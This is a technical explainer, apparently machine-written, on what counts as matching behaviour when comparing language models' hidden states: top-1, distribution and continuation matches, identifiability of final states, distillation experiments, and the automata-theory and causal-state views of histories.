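# What counts as behaviorally identical when comparing a language model's internal states

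## Three ways to say that two outputs are the same

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, and much research tries to establish what those numbers do. One common method is to collect pairs of runs in which the model behaved the same way, then compare the hidden states to see whether the processing was also the same. The answer depends on what counts as behaving the same way. It can mean that both runs give the highest probability to the same next word, that both give every candidate next word the same probability, or that both give every possible continuation of the text the same probability.

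### From text to a chosen token

The model works on tokens: words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers revises the vector at every position in the text. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the revision at layer $\ell$ as an addition:

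$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state, the vector that the model holds at that layer and token position. The attention term brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward term transforms what is already at this one. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token $v$ a raw score, its logit $z_v$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

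$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Aboulalaâ (2026) points out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that adding the same constant to every logit leaves these probabilities unchanged. The probabilities still determine the difference between any two logits, which equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities because the shared denominator cancels.

Aboulalaâ stresses that the model outputs a whole distribution over tokens, and that choosing one is a separate step. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. Either way, the software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again, until the chosen token is a special one that marks the end. A setting called temperature divides the logits before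 the softmax, and low values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) show that sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero. They also note that greedy decoding may not find the most probable text, because a less likely first token can lead to a more likely text overall.

### What the two runs share

Pairs of runs differ in what they hold constant, and this affects how the hidden states can be compared.

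A researcher may give one model two inputs. *TokDrift* (2025), for example, uses rules to rewrite program code so that it splits into tokens differently, and compares Qwen-32B's hidden states before and after the rewrite. Both states belong to the same vector space, so the researcher can subtract one from the other or measure the angle between them.

A researcher may instead keep the model and input fixed and replace part of a hidden state with its value from another run, a method called activation patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe running a model on "The Colosseum is in" with some internal values taken from a run on "The Louvre is in", then measuring the logits for "Rome" and "Paris". Everything the model computed before the patch is the same as in the unpatched run, so any other difference in hidden states must be downstream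 of the patch.

A comparison can also involve two models reading the same input. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) feeds the same text to an original model and to compressed copies of it, and compares their next-token distributions at each position. Outputs are easy to compare if the models share a vocabulary, but hidden states are harder. Two separately trained models may have hidden-state vectors of different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the fifth number in one has no particular relation to the fifth number in the other. Hidden states are easier to compare between a model and a compressed copy that keeps all its layers, because the copy starts from the original's weights.

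### The definitions

Let $p$ and $q$ be the next-token distributions in the two runs. There is a top-1 match when both have the same most probable token:

$$\arg\max_v p(v) = \arg\max_v q(v)$$

When the most probable token differs, the change is a flip. How easily a flip can happen depends on the margin, the gap in log-probability between the most likely token $i_1$ and the runner-up $i_2$:

$$g = \log p(i_1) - \log p(i_2) = z_{i_1} - z_{i_2}$$

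There is an exact distribution match when $p(v) = q(v)$ for every token $v$, or equivalently when the two sets of logits differ only by a constant. An approximate distribution match requires some distance between $p$ and $q$ to stay below a stated tolerance. Two measures are common:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_v |p(v) - q(v)| \qquad \text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

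Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event, the interpretation used in *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026). The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of their token probabilities, weighted by the first distribution, so swapping $p$ and $q$ can change its value. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

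A continuation match looks past the next token. Write $P(t \mid s)$ for the probability that the model continues prompt $s$ with the stretch of text $t$. Two prompts $s$ and $s'$ have an exact continuation match when

$$P(t \mid s) = P(t \mid s') \quad \text{for every finite } t$$

with the end marker counted as a token. For two models, the prompt stays the same and the two sides of the equation come from different models. Liu, Trager and colleagues (2023), in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models*, define the meaning of a prompt for a model in nearly this way. They score each continuation by its probability per token, and treat two prompts as indistinguishable to the model if all continuations score the same. The idea has a precedent in automata theory, where the possible futures of a string define the state it leads to. They consider the one-token version "very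 incomplete" as an account of meaning, because a common word such as "The" is often the likeliest continuation whatever the prompt was about.

A single pass of the model gives the full next-token distribution, which is enough to check both top-1 and distribution match at that position. Continuation match can only be estimated, usually up to some maximum length, because the set of continuations is infinite. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, explain that researchers estimate the KL divergence over whole texts by generating samples. The simple estimate is noisy and can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Because the divergence over a text is a sum of one-step divergences, Amini and colleagues sample the beginnings of texts but compute each one-step term exactly over the vocabulary, which never increases the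 variance. Liu and colleagues found that ten to twenty sampled continuations per prompt were enough to approximate their distances.

### An example with yes, no and maybe

Suppose a model's answer to a question can start with one of only three tokens. The table gives the probability of each token after four prompts, and the distance of each distribution from the one for prompt A.

| Prompt | yes | no | maybe | TV from A | KL from A (nats) | Top token |
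|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.105 | yes |
| C | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.090 | no |

A and B have a top-1 match, and under greedy decoding both produce "yes". Their distributions are some way apart. The total variation of 0.20 is the gap on the event "yes", and the KL divergence from A to B is

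$$0.60\log\tfrac{0.60}{0.40} + 0.30\log\tfrac{0.30}{0.35} + 0.10\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.25} \approx 0.105$$

In the other direction it is about 0.121. The margins differ more, at 0.69 nats for A and 0.13 for B. A small disturbance to the logits could change B's answer to "no", but changing A's would take a much larger one.

Prompt C has exactly the same next-token distribution as A, but the two differ one step later. After "yes", the model stops with probability 0.9 if the prompt was A and 0.2 if it was C. The complete answer "yes" therefore has probability 0.60 × 0.9 = 0.54 under A and 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12 under C. The first step adds nothing to the KL divergence over whole texts, and the second adds at least 0.69 nats, several times the distance between A and B. So A and C have a distribution match but no continuation match.

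Comparing single samples would be a poor way to tell whether two outputs are the same, because even two independent draws from prompt A agree on the first token only 46 percent of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). A researcher needs to either draw many samples from each prompt or read the probabilities directly.

The total variation between A and B also depends on temperature. It rises from 0.20 to about 0.32 at a temperature of 0.5, then falls to zero as the temperature approaches zero, because the probability of "yes" approaches 1 for both prompts. Outputs that match exactly at one positive temperature match exactly at all of them, but outputs that match within a tolerance at one temperature may differ by more than that at another. A tolerance therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the temperature.

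Prompts A and C are an idealization. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) summarizes a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, for almost every setting of the model's parameters, different prompts lead to different hidden states, and sketches how the result extends to output distributions. Under the assumptions of that proof, a real model essentially never produces exactly the same output distribution for two different prompts. Researchers can instead find distributions in their data that match to within a tolerance.

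### Looser forms in practice

Many experiments compare the generated texts rather than probabilities. They test whether a parser extracts the same final answer from both texts, whether both answers are correct, or whether the texts mean the same thing.

Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured several of these forms side by side. They ran the same models on the same prompts with greedy decoding, changing only the 16-bit format used to store numbers, from BF16 to FP16. The token sequences differed on 49 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the model and benchmark. On a programming benchmark, they also ran the generated code and recorded whether it passed. TinyLlama-1.1B produced identical tokens on 32 percent of problems but the same pass-or-fail outcome on 100 percent. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the figures were 26.2 and 97.6 percent.

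A weak model's outputs can easily agree on correctness, since two programs that fail for unrelated reasons count as the same. The Qwen figure is more informative because that model solves about half the benchmark. On grade-school mathematics problems, however, the change of format altered whether the final answer was right for 19 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's prompts.

Distributions can also be compared by meaning. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) combines token probabilities into probabilities of complete continuations, groups the continuations by meaning, and adds up the probabilities in each group. On this measure A and C might match after all. If the model continues C's "yes" with "it is", the affirmative group has a probability of 0.60 for both prompts, but if it continues with "but only on Sundays", the prompts don't match. The result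 depends on how the researcher groups the continuations.

### Which match implies which

Under the exact definitions, a continuation match implies a distribution match, because two prompts that give equal probability to every stretch of following text do so for stretches one token long. A distribution match implies a top-1 match, because equal distributions have the same largest entry. Neither converse is true, as C and B show.

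Ties are the exception, and they are more common than they sound. A 16-bit format can represent only certain values, so two nearly equal logits often round to the same number, and the software then chooses between the tokens by an arbitrary rule. Felicio found exact ties for first place at a median of 1.16 percent of greedy steps, and up to 6.21 percent in some settings. Du and colleagues examined 59 TinyLlama prompts whose outputs differed between formats and found a margin of exactly zero in 30 of them.

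The implications weaken once a tolerance is allowed. Felicio proves that the top token can change only if the total variation is at least half the gap in probability between the top two tokens. For prompt A that gap is 0.30, so any distribution less than 0.15 away must also favor "yes". For prompt B the gap is 0.05, so the guarantee holds only below 0.025. No single tolerance is safe for every prompt. Prompt D is exactly as far from A as B is in total variation, and closer in KL divergence, yet its top token is "no". Keeping only prompts with a KL divergence from A below 0.10 nats would therefore accept D and reject B, while requiring the same top token would accept B and reject D.

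An approximate match between continuation distributions guarantees a close match at the next token only under some distances. Total variation at the first token can't exceed total variation over whole texts, because any event about the first token, such as "the text begins with yes", is also an event about the whole text. The same bound holds for KL divergence. A distance averaged over tokens can be small even when the first-token distributions differ much more. If A and B gave identical probabilities for the hundred tokens after the first, their gap of 0.105 nats would average about 0.001 nats per token.

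Answer-level forms fit even less well into the order. If one run opens with "yes" and another with "The answer is yes", their parsed answers match but their top-1 tokens don't. Two runs can also share a first token and then reach opposite conclusions. An exact continuation match does guarantee the same distribution of parsed answers, though two individual samples can still disagree.

Outputs can also vary for reasons unrelated to the prompt or the model's weights. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces one source to server load. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the number of requests the server processes together, so the same prompt can return different text at temperature zero. The effect depends heavily on numerical precision. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*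 (2025) reports that, for one 7-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems, more than 90 percent of greedy outputs diverged across configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in a 32-bit format. Any tolerance has to be at least as wide as the variation between repeated runs of the same case, or it will count some of those runs as different.

Researchers apply a definition of sameness to data as a matching filter, a rule that keeps only the cases whose outputs count as the same. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) observes that infinitely many internal states could lead to the same selected word, so some differences in hidden states are to be expected under any filter on chosen words. The choice of filter affects what one may conclude about a model's processing, because each filter leaves different explanations open for those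 differences. If A and B pass a top-1 filter and their hidden states differ, the difference may only produce the two sets of probabilities, which the filter does not compare. If A and C pass a distribution filter, the difference may prepare what comes after "yes". Only a continuation match rules out both explanations, but it is the hardest of the three to verify. Each filter also biases the sample it leaves. For example, cases with a wide margin pass a top-1 filter more easily than cases near a tie.

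## What theory says about hidden states when outputs match at one token

The last step in a language model is a matrix multiplication, so researchers can work backwards from the probabilities to the hidden state that produced them. If two outputs share the same most likely token (a top-1 match), their hidden states can still differ widely. An exact match of the full distributions means that the hidden states are identical within one model, or related by a linear map between two models. In practice, researchers usually have probabilities that are close but not equal, and how much these reveal about the hidden states depends on how closeness is measured.

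### The region that shares a top token

Let $h$ be the final state, meaning the hidden state at the last layer after the model's last rescaling. Each token $v$ has an output vector $w_v$, which is its row in the output matrix, and its logit is the dot product $z_v = w_v \cdot h$. Token $i$ is the most probable, allowing for ties, whenever

$$(w_i - w_v)\cdot h \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

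Each inequality restricts the final state to one side of a flat boundary through the origin. The states that satisfy all the inequalities form a cone. If two states lie in the cone, so do all the points on the line between them and all positive multiples of either state. In most current models, the final normalization fixes the vector's size, which removes one dimension out of thousands.

The example with "yes", "no" and "maybe" fits in two dimensions. Suppose the output vectors are (1, 0) for "yes", (0, 1) for "no" and (0, 0) for "maybe", with no rescaling. The two numbers in a final state are then the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", each minus the log-probability of "maybe".

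| Prompt | Final state | Top token | Distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.79, 1.10) | yes | 0 |
| B | (0.47, 0.34) | yes | 1.53 |
| D | (1.39, 1.61) | no | 0.65 |

The "yes" region is a 135-degree wedge containing every point whose first number is positive and larger than its second. B is more than twice as far from A as D is, but D lies across the boundary, so a top-1 filter discards D and keeps B.

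The distance from a state to the nearest boundary is

$$\min_{v \ne i} \frac{z_i - z_v}{\|w_i - w_v\|}$$

The top token can't flip unless the state changes by at least 0.49 for A or 0.09 for B. Whether a larger change flips it depends on the direction. For example, if A moves in the direction (1, 1), its top token remains "yes" however far it moves.

The identity of one token among 50,000 carries at most 16 bits, so matching it only loosely constrains a final state that holds hundreds or thousands of numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* that, in real models, the stability of late-layer states differed greatly even among questions that a model had answered correctly.

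### Equal probabilities, equal final states

Now suppose that two inputs to the same model give every token the same probability. Let their final states be $h$ and $h'$. Differences between log-probabilities equal differences between logits, so for any two tokens $u$ and $v$

$$(w_v - w_u)\cdot h = (w_v - w_u)\cdot h' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (w_v - w_u)\cdot(h - h') = 0$$

The vector $h - h'$ is perpendicular to every difference between output vectors. If those differences span the space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to all of them, so $h = h'$.

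The differences can span a space of $d$ dimensions only if there are at least $d + 1$ tokens. Language models have many more. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, whose vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens far exceeds the dimension of its final states. A large vocabulary doesn't guarantee that the differences span the space. If they don't, some directions in the final state affect no probability, and the final states of two inputs can differ along those directions without changing the output probabilities.

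The equality applies only to the hidden state after the final rescaling. A common form of rescaling divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, so a state and twice that state give the same result. Before rescaling, the last layer's output is a sum, and two runs can reach the same total by adding different vectors.

States at earlier positions can differ too. Prompts A and C from the example have the same next-token distribution and therefore the same final state, but their continuations differ after "yes". In a standard transformer, the final state at a position serves only to compute the logits there. When the model processes the next token, its attention layers use lower-layer states from earlier positions, so those states must differ between A and C.

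Different prompts almost never give exactly equal distributions, and the argument weakens if the distributions only have to match within a tolerance. In the two-dimensional example, the states (20, 10) and (20, −10) have the same length, so a rule that fixes the length would not exclude either. Both give "yes" a probability above 0.9999, and the total variation between their output distributions is about 0.00005. Yet the states are 20 units apart, at an angle of 53 degrees. The logit for "no" differs by 20, but "no" is so unlikely in both cases that this hardly affects the probabilities.

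A tolerance on the logits would have caught this. Let $\bar z$ be the logits after subtracting their mean, and let $\sigma$ be the smallest factor by which the output matrix, centered in the same way, stretches any direction. Then

$$\|h - h'\| \le \frac{\|\bar z - \bar z'\|}{\sigma}$$

If all the logits are close, the final states are close, provided that $\sigma$ is not tiny. No such bound holds for total variation or KL divergence alone. For a given value of either, the final states can differ most where the model is most confident.

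### Two models and the linear identifiability theorem

Two separately trained models have different output vectors, so equal probabilities no longer force equal states. They do force a close relationship. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate and prove a theorem that earlier work by Roeder and others had established. It requires a diversity condition on one of the models: its final states across all inputs must span the whole space, and so must the differences between its output vectors. If both models then give the same distribution on every input, there is a single invertible matrix $A$ such that

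$$h(x) = A\,h'(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

The proof extends the subtraction above. For final states with $m$ numbers, choose a reference token and $m$ other tokens whose output vectors, after subtracting the reference token's, are linearly independent. Put these differences into the columns of a matrix $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. Equal log-probability differences give

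$$L^\top h(x) = L'^\top h'(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad h(x) = L^{-\top} L'^\top h'(x)$$

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on the input, and it is invertible because the first model's final states span the space. If the two models are the same, $L = L'$ and the matrix is the identity, which recovers the result for one model.

The outputs cannot determine the final states any further, because multiplying every final state by an invertible matrix $A$ and every output vector by the inverse transpose of $A$ leaves all the logits unchanged. This affects which comparisons between models make sense, because a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads some property from a hidden state) on one model has an exact counterpart in the other, but angles and distances between states may not carry over.

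The two models need the same vocabulary and the same number of dimensions in their final states, but their architectures can otherwise differ. Testing the relationship on data requires more prompts than dimensions, because otherwise a linear map will almost always fit perfectly, whatever the two models compute.

### Small KL divergence, unrelated final states

The theorem assumes that the two distributions are exactly equal. Nielsen and colleagues proved in the 2025 paper that its conclusion need not hold when the distributions are only close in KL divergence.

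They use canonical correlation to measure how close two sets of states are to being related by a linear map. The method finds one direction in each set such that the inputs' coordinates along the two directions correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats the search in the remaining directions. The mean canonical correlation is the average of the resulting correlations. It is 1 when a linear map, with a shift if necessary, turns one set into the other, and near 0 when the sets have almost no linear relationship.

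The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions:

1. Arrange the output vectors of several labels around a circle of radius $\rho$. Give each input a final state that points closest to the vector of its own label.
2. Build a second model by placing the labels around the circle in a different order. Move each input's state along with its label, keeping its length and its angle to the label's vector.
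3. Choose an order that no linear map can produce. An invertible linear map of the plane either preserves the order of directions around the circle or reverses it, so any other reordering will do.
4. Increase $\rho$ and leave the final states where they are. In both models, the logit gap between an input's own label and every other label grows in proportion to $\rho$, so the probability of the right label approaches 1.

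The KL divergence then goes to zero. For the correct label, both probabilities approach 1, so their log-ratio vanishes. For every other label, the log-ratio can grow in proportion to $\rho$, but the probability that weights it shrinks exponentially. The final states don't change, so they remain as far from a linear relationship as before.

In a simulation of such pairs, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats as $\rho$ rose from 3 to 18, while the mean canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001. The two models have the same top label on every input at every value of $\rho$, so the pair would pass a top-1 filter and, when $\rho$ is large enough, any realistic KL tolerance. They differ in how they rank the labels to which both give low probability. A linear relationship between the hidden states is guaranteed only when the divergence is exactly zero.

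Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, and restricted their final states to two dimensions. In one training run the states for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another they lay between those for automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This illustrates the reordering but not the theorem's limit, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1 nats. Using only two dimensions also nearly forces the ten classes into a circle.

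Language models may be less exposed to the problem because the construction needs every input to have one dominant label. Many positions in text meet that condition, but at many others several tokens are plausible, and a different arrangement would produce a noticeable KL divergence there. Greater width may also help. In experiments on synthetic data with layers 16 to 256 units wide, wider networks ended up with more similar final states across random seeds.

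### Logit distance and what it guarantees

The 2026 paper measures closeness by logit distance, the root mean squared difference between the centered logit vectors of two models:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\|\bar z(x) - \bar z'(x)\|^2$$

Every token counts equally, however unlikely it is. Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation between the final states:

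$$\text{mean canonical correlation} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here $m$ is the number of dimensions, and $\mu_m$ is the variance of one model's logits along the least used dimension. Suppose $m = 50$ and the squared logit distance is 1. If $\mu_m$ is 0.1, the correlation must be at least 0.8. If $\mu_m$ is 0.02, the lower bound falls to zero and the guarantee is worthless. The guarantee is weak for a model that barely uses some of its dimensions, because two models can disagree about those dimensions while their logits remain almost the same.

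KL divergence gives a guarantee only indirectly. If both models assign every token a probability of at least $\tau$, with $\tau$ below one third, then

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\text{KL}$$

where KL is the divergence averaged over inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can't exceed 1/50,000, and only a uniform distribution reaches that value. Even then, the factor in front of the KL divergence is about 23 million. To guarantee a squared logit distance below 1, the divergence would have to be below about 0.00000004 nats. If the least likely token has a probability of $10^{-10}$, the factor rises to about $2 \times 10^{13}$.

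Nielsen and colleagues prove that the dependence on $\tau$ is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. KL divergence can be small even when log-probabilities differ greatly. Suppose one model gives a rare outcome a probability of 0.001, another gives it 0.000001, and the remaining probability goes to a second outcome. The KL divergence from the first model to the second is about 0.006 nats, but the log-probabilities of the rare outcome differ by 6.9. Replacing KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is symmetric, does not help.

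Logit distance is also a flawed definition of sameness, because it can be large even when the probabilities are nearly the same. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, raising half the logits by 0.1 and lowering the other half by 0.1 produces a squared distance of 500, but would barely change the probabilities. If a model's logits for implausible tokens are mostly noise, a strict tolerance will reject pairs for reasons unrelated to how they process the text. Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off.

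### Students that copy a teacher

Nielsen and colleagues tested the theory with distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's outputs. Some students minimized KL divergence from the teacher. Others minimized the sum of either the squared or the absolute differences between their logits and the teacher's. The experiments used five teachers per dataset and five students of each kind per teacher.

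The synthetic dataset has two-dimensional points in seven classes, arranged along interleaved spirals, and the models had two-dimensional final states. For CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes, the teacher had 50 layers and the students had 18, all with 50-dimensional final states. The third dataset contains generated images of birds, each labeled with one of 33 species and one of 33 attributes, such as crest color. The teachers were trained on both labels, so that a linear classifier could predict the attribute from their ten-dimensional final states. The students were trained only on the teachers' distributions over species.

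| Dataset | Student's training loss | Label accuracy | KL from teacher (nats) | Logit distance | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | 0.046 | 77 | 0.580 |
| Synthetic | Absolute logit | 0.999 | 0.006 | 2.9 | 0.999 |
| Synthetic | Squared logit | 0.999 | 0.002 | 3.2 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | 1.29 | 23.5 | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 | Absolute logit | 0.492 | 1.33 | 17.0 | 0.767 |
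| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit | 0.493 | 1.32 | 17.1 | 0.763 |
| Birds | KL | 0.929 | 0.645 | 373 | 0.417 |
| Birds | Absolute logit | 0.922 | 0.151 | 34 | 0.993 |
| Birds | Squared logit | 0.919 | 0.173 | 32 | 0.994 |

On the synthetic data, the teachers also reached an accuracy of 0.999. Teacher and student were each wrong on about one input in a thousand, so they must have given the same top label on roughly 99.8 percent of inputs. But the KL-trained students' final states had only a moderate linear relationship to the teacher's, while the logit-trained students' final states matched the teacher's almost perfectly.

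On the bird images, a student could have a near-perfect top-1 score even though linear classifiers could barely recover the attribute from its final states. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.92 for the teachers, 0.75 and 0.72 for the logit-trained students, and 0.055 for the KL-trained students, where guessing would give about 0.03. Yet the KL-trained students were slightly better than the others at naming the species. Giving them more dimensions barely improved recovery of the attribute. The KL-trained students matched the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, while the logit-trained students needed six.

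These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training loss at a fixed KL divergence. On the synthetic and bird data, the logit-trained students also had a KL divergence from the teacher several times lower than the KL-trained students did, so a stricter KL tolerance would have separated the two groups as well. A plausible reason is that KL training gives a weak signal once the teacher's probabilities are close to 0 and 1. CIFAR-100 comes closest to a fair comparison. The KL-trained students had a slightly lower KL divergence there, but their canonical correlation was still much lower. However, distributions that diverge by 1.3 nats are far from matching, and we can't tell from an accuracy near one half how often the student and teacher chose the same label. None of the experiments used a language model.

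### Hidden layers with room to spare

The last-layer results rely on output vectors that span the space. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied hidden layers where this need not hold. They began with a network of two linear layers, whose output is $W_2 W_1 x$ and whose hidden vector is $W_1 x$. For any invertible matrix $Q$, replacing $W_1$ with $Q W_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2 Q^{-1}$ changes the hidden vectors but keeps the output the same for every input.

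So far this is the same linear freedom as in the identifiability theorem. There is more freedom when the hidden layer is larger than the task requires. The first layer can then pass on irrelevant information about the input, as long as the second layer discards it or cancels it out. Braun and colleagues derived a formula for all the weights that solve a given task. To illustrate how much the hidden vectors can vary, they picked a solution in which those vectors form the shape of an elephant.

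They found similar freedom in a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden units that classifies handwritten digits. They optimized the weights until the hidden vectors for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted digit to stay the same for every training image. In effect, they searched for an extreme case that would still pass a top-1 filter. They then made only changes that preserve the outputs exactly, such as adding hidden units whose outgoing weights are zero. Even these changes stopped the similarities between hidden vectors from reflecting the task.

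This result is consistent with the identifiability theorem, even though the hidden layer is also the last one before the output, because the network has only ten outputs. Ten output vectors have at most nine independent differences, so at least 1,015 of the 1,024 hidden directions have no effect on the probabilities. By contrast, the last layer of a language model has tens of thousands of output vectors for at most some thousands of directions.

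Common methods for comparing hidden states can mislead. In simulations with linear networks, Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden vectors from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on the kind of solution each network had, much less on whether they computed the same function. They also fitted a linear decoder to a network's hidden vectors, then let the weights drift among solutions to the same task. The decoder's error soon rose, although the network's output on the training data had not changed.

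The hidden states of trained networks are probably less arbitrary than the elephant examples suggest. Braun and colleagues prove that linear networks that are as robust as possible to random noise in their weights must have small hidden vectors and output weights. All such solutions have the same hidden vectors up to a rotation or reflection. Training methods that favor small weights move networks toward these solutions. Neither robustness to input noise nor accuracy on new data imposes the same restriction.

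### Middle layers

None of these theorems covers the middle layers of a language model. The last-layer proof works because the same fixed output vectors turn every final state into logits. A middle layer's states pass through more layers, which are nonlinear and also use information from other positions. In the 2025 paper, Nielsen and colleagues describe the identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem. The theorem also applies to two models of different depths, where a middle layer in one may have no counterpart in the other.

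When one model runs on two inputs, the weights are the same in both runs, so rearranged weights can't explain a difference between the hidden states. The later layers can still map two distant middle states to nearly the same final state. How far apart those middle states can be depends on the weights and inputs, and the last layer's equations don't limit the distance.

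## Sequence theory: the same next token, different futures

Continuation match is the strictest of the three definitions. Two histories (texts so far) match only if each possible continuation has the same probability after one as after the other. Researchers arrived at this idea twice, in automata theory and in the study of random processes, both times while asking how much of the past a machine has to remember.

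### How much of the past to remember

John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the older result in the late 1950s. It concerns formal languages, which are sets of permitted strings. Two strings $u$ and $v$ are equivalent for a language $L$ if no suffix separates them:

$$u \equiv_L v \iff \text{for every suffix } z,\ uz \in L \text{ exactly when } vz \in L$$

The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a machine with finitely many states can recognize the language if and only if this relation sorts all strings into finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has one state per class. For example, the smallest machine that reads binary numbers and accepts multiples of 3 has three states, one for each possible remainder, and stores nothing else about the digits.

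The theorem deals only with whether a continuation is permitted. Causal states, which James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, also account for how probable each continuation is. They belong to computational mechanics, a theory of how random processes store and use information about their past. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) put two histories in the same causal state when both give the same distribution over all futures. They describe a series of increasingly fine groupings, where the first groups histories by their distribution over the next symbol, the second by their distribution over the next two symbols, and so on. A distribution match is the first grouping, and an exact continuation match is the limit of the series.

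Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the causal state predicts the future as well as the complete history does. Any other way of grouping histories that predicts equally well may split a causal state, but can't merge two of them (apart from histories with probability zero). A perfect predictor must therefore retain some difference between histories with different futures. Its hidden states may also differ between histories with the same future, but that difference will never affect its output.

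They also prove that the current causal state and the next symbol together determine the next causal state. So if two histories match in all continuations, they still match after the same token is added to both, whereas histories that match only on the next token may not.

### Two random bits and their exclusive-or

Suppose a source emits two random bits, then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are equal. It then starts again with two new random bits. At any moment the source is in one of five situations:

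| Bits so far in the group of three | Probability that the next bit is 1 | Next two bits |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 00, 01, 10 or 11, each 1/4 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 00 or 11, each 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 01 or 10, each 1/2 |
| 01 or 10 | 1 | 10 or 11, each 1/2 |
| 00 or 11 | 0 | 00 or 01, each 1/2 |

Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second bit is 50/50. If the second bit is 1, the third must be 1 in one case and 0 in the other. The total variation between the two histories is 0 for the next bit, so they pass even the strictest next-token filter. For the next two bits it is 1, the maximum, because the histories have no two-bit continuation in common.

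A next-token filter can't distinguish the first three rows of the table. Looking two bits ahead separates all five.

### A transformer trained on the exclusive-or source

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a trained network distinguishes such histories. Their source was a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between a few internal states and emits a token at each move. The exclusive-or source has five of these generator states, one for each row of the table.

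Someone who starts reading partway through the stream doesn't know where a group of three begins. The best possible summary of what they have read is a belief state, which gives the probability of each generator state. If $\eta$ is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and the next token is $x$, then Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

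Entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(x)}$ is the probability that the source, when in state $i$, emits $x$ and moves to state $j$. Multiplying by $\mathbf{1}$, a column of ones, gives the sum that normalizes the new belief. For the exclusive-or source, this rule produces 36 different belief states. Each consists of five probabilities that sum to one, so the belief states are points in a four-dimensional space and the distances between them are well defined.

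Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next token. It had four layers, 64 numbers per hidden state and a context of ten tokens. They recorded its hidden states on all possible inputs and used linear regression to predict the correct belief state from them. For comparison, they did the same with Mess3, a source with three generator states and three tokens. In Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief state.

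With Mess3, the regression recovered the beliefs from the last layer, including the fractal pattern they form. With the exclusive-or source, it failed on each layer taken alone, including the last, but succeeded when Shai and colleagues joined the hidden states from all the layers into one vector.

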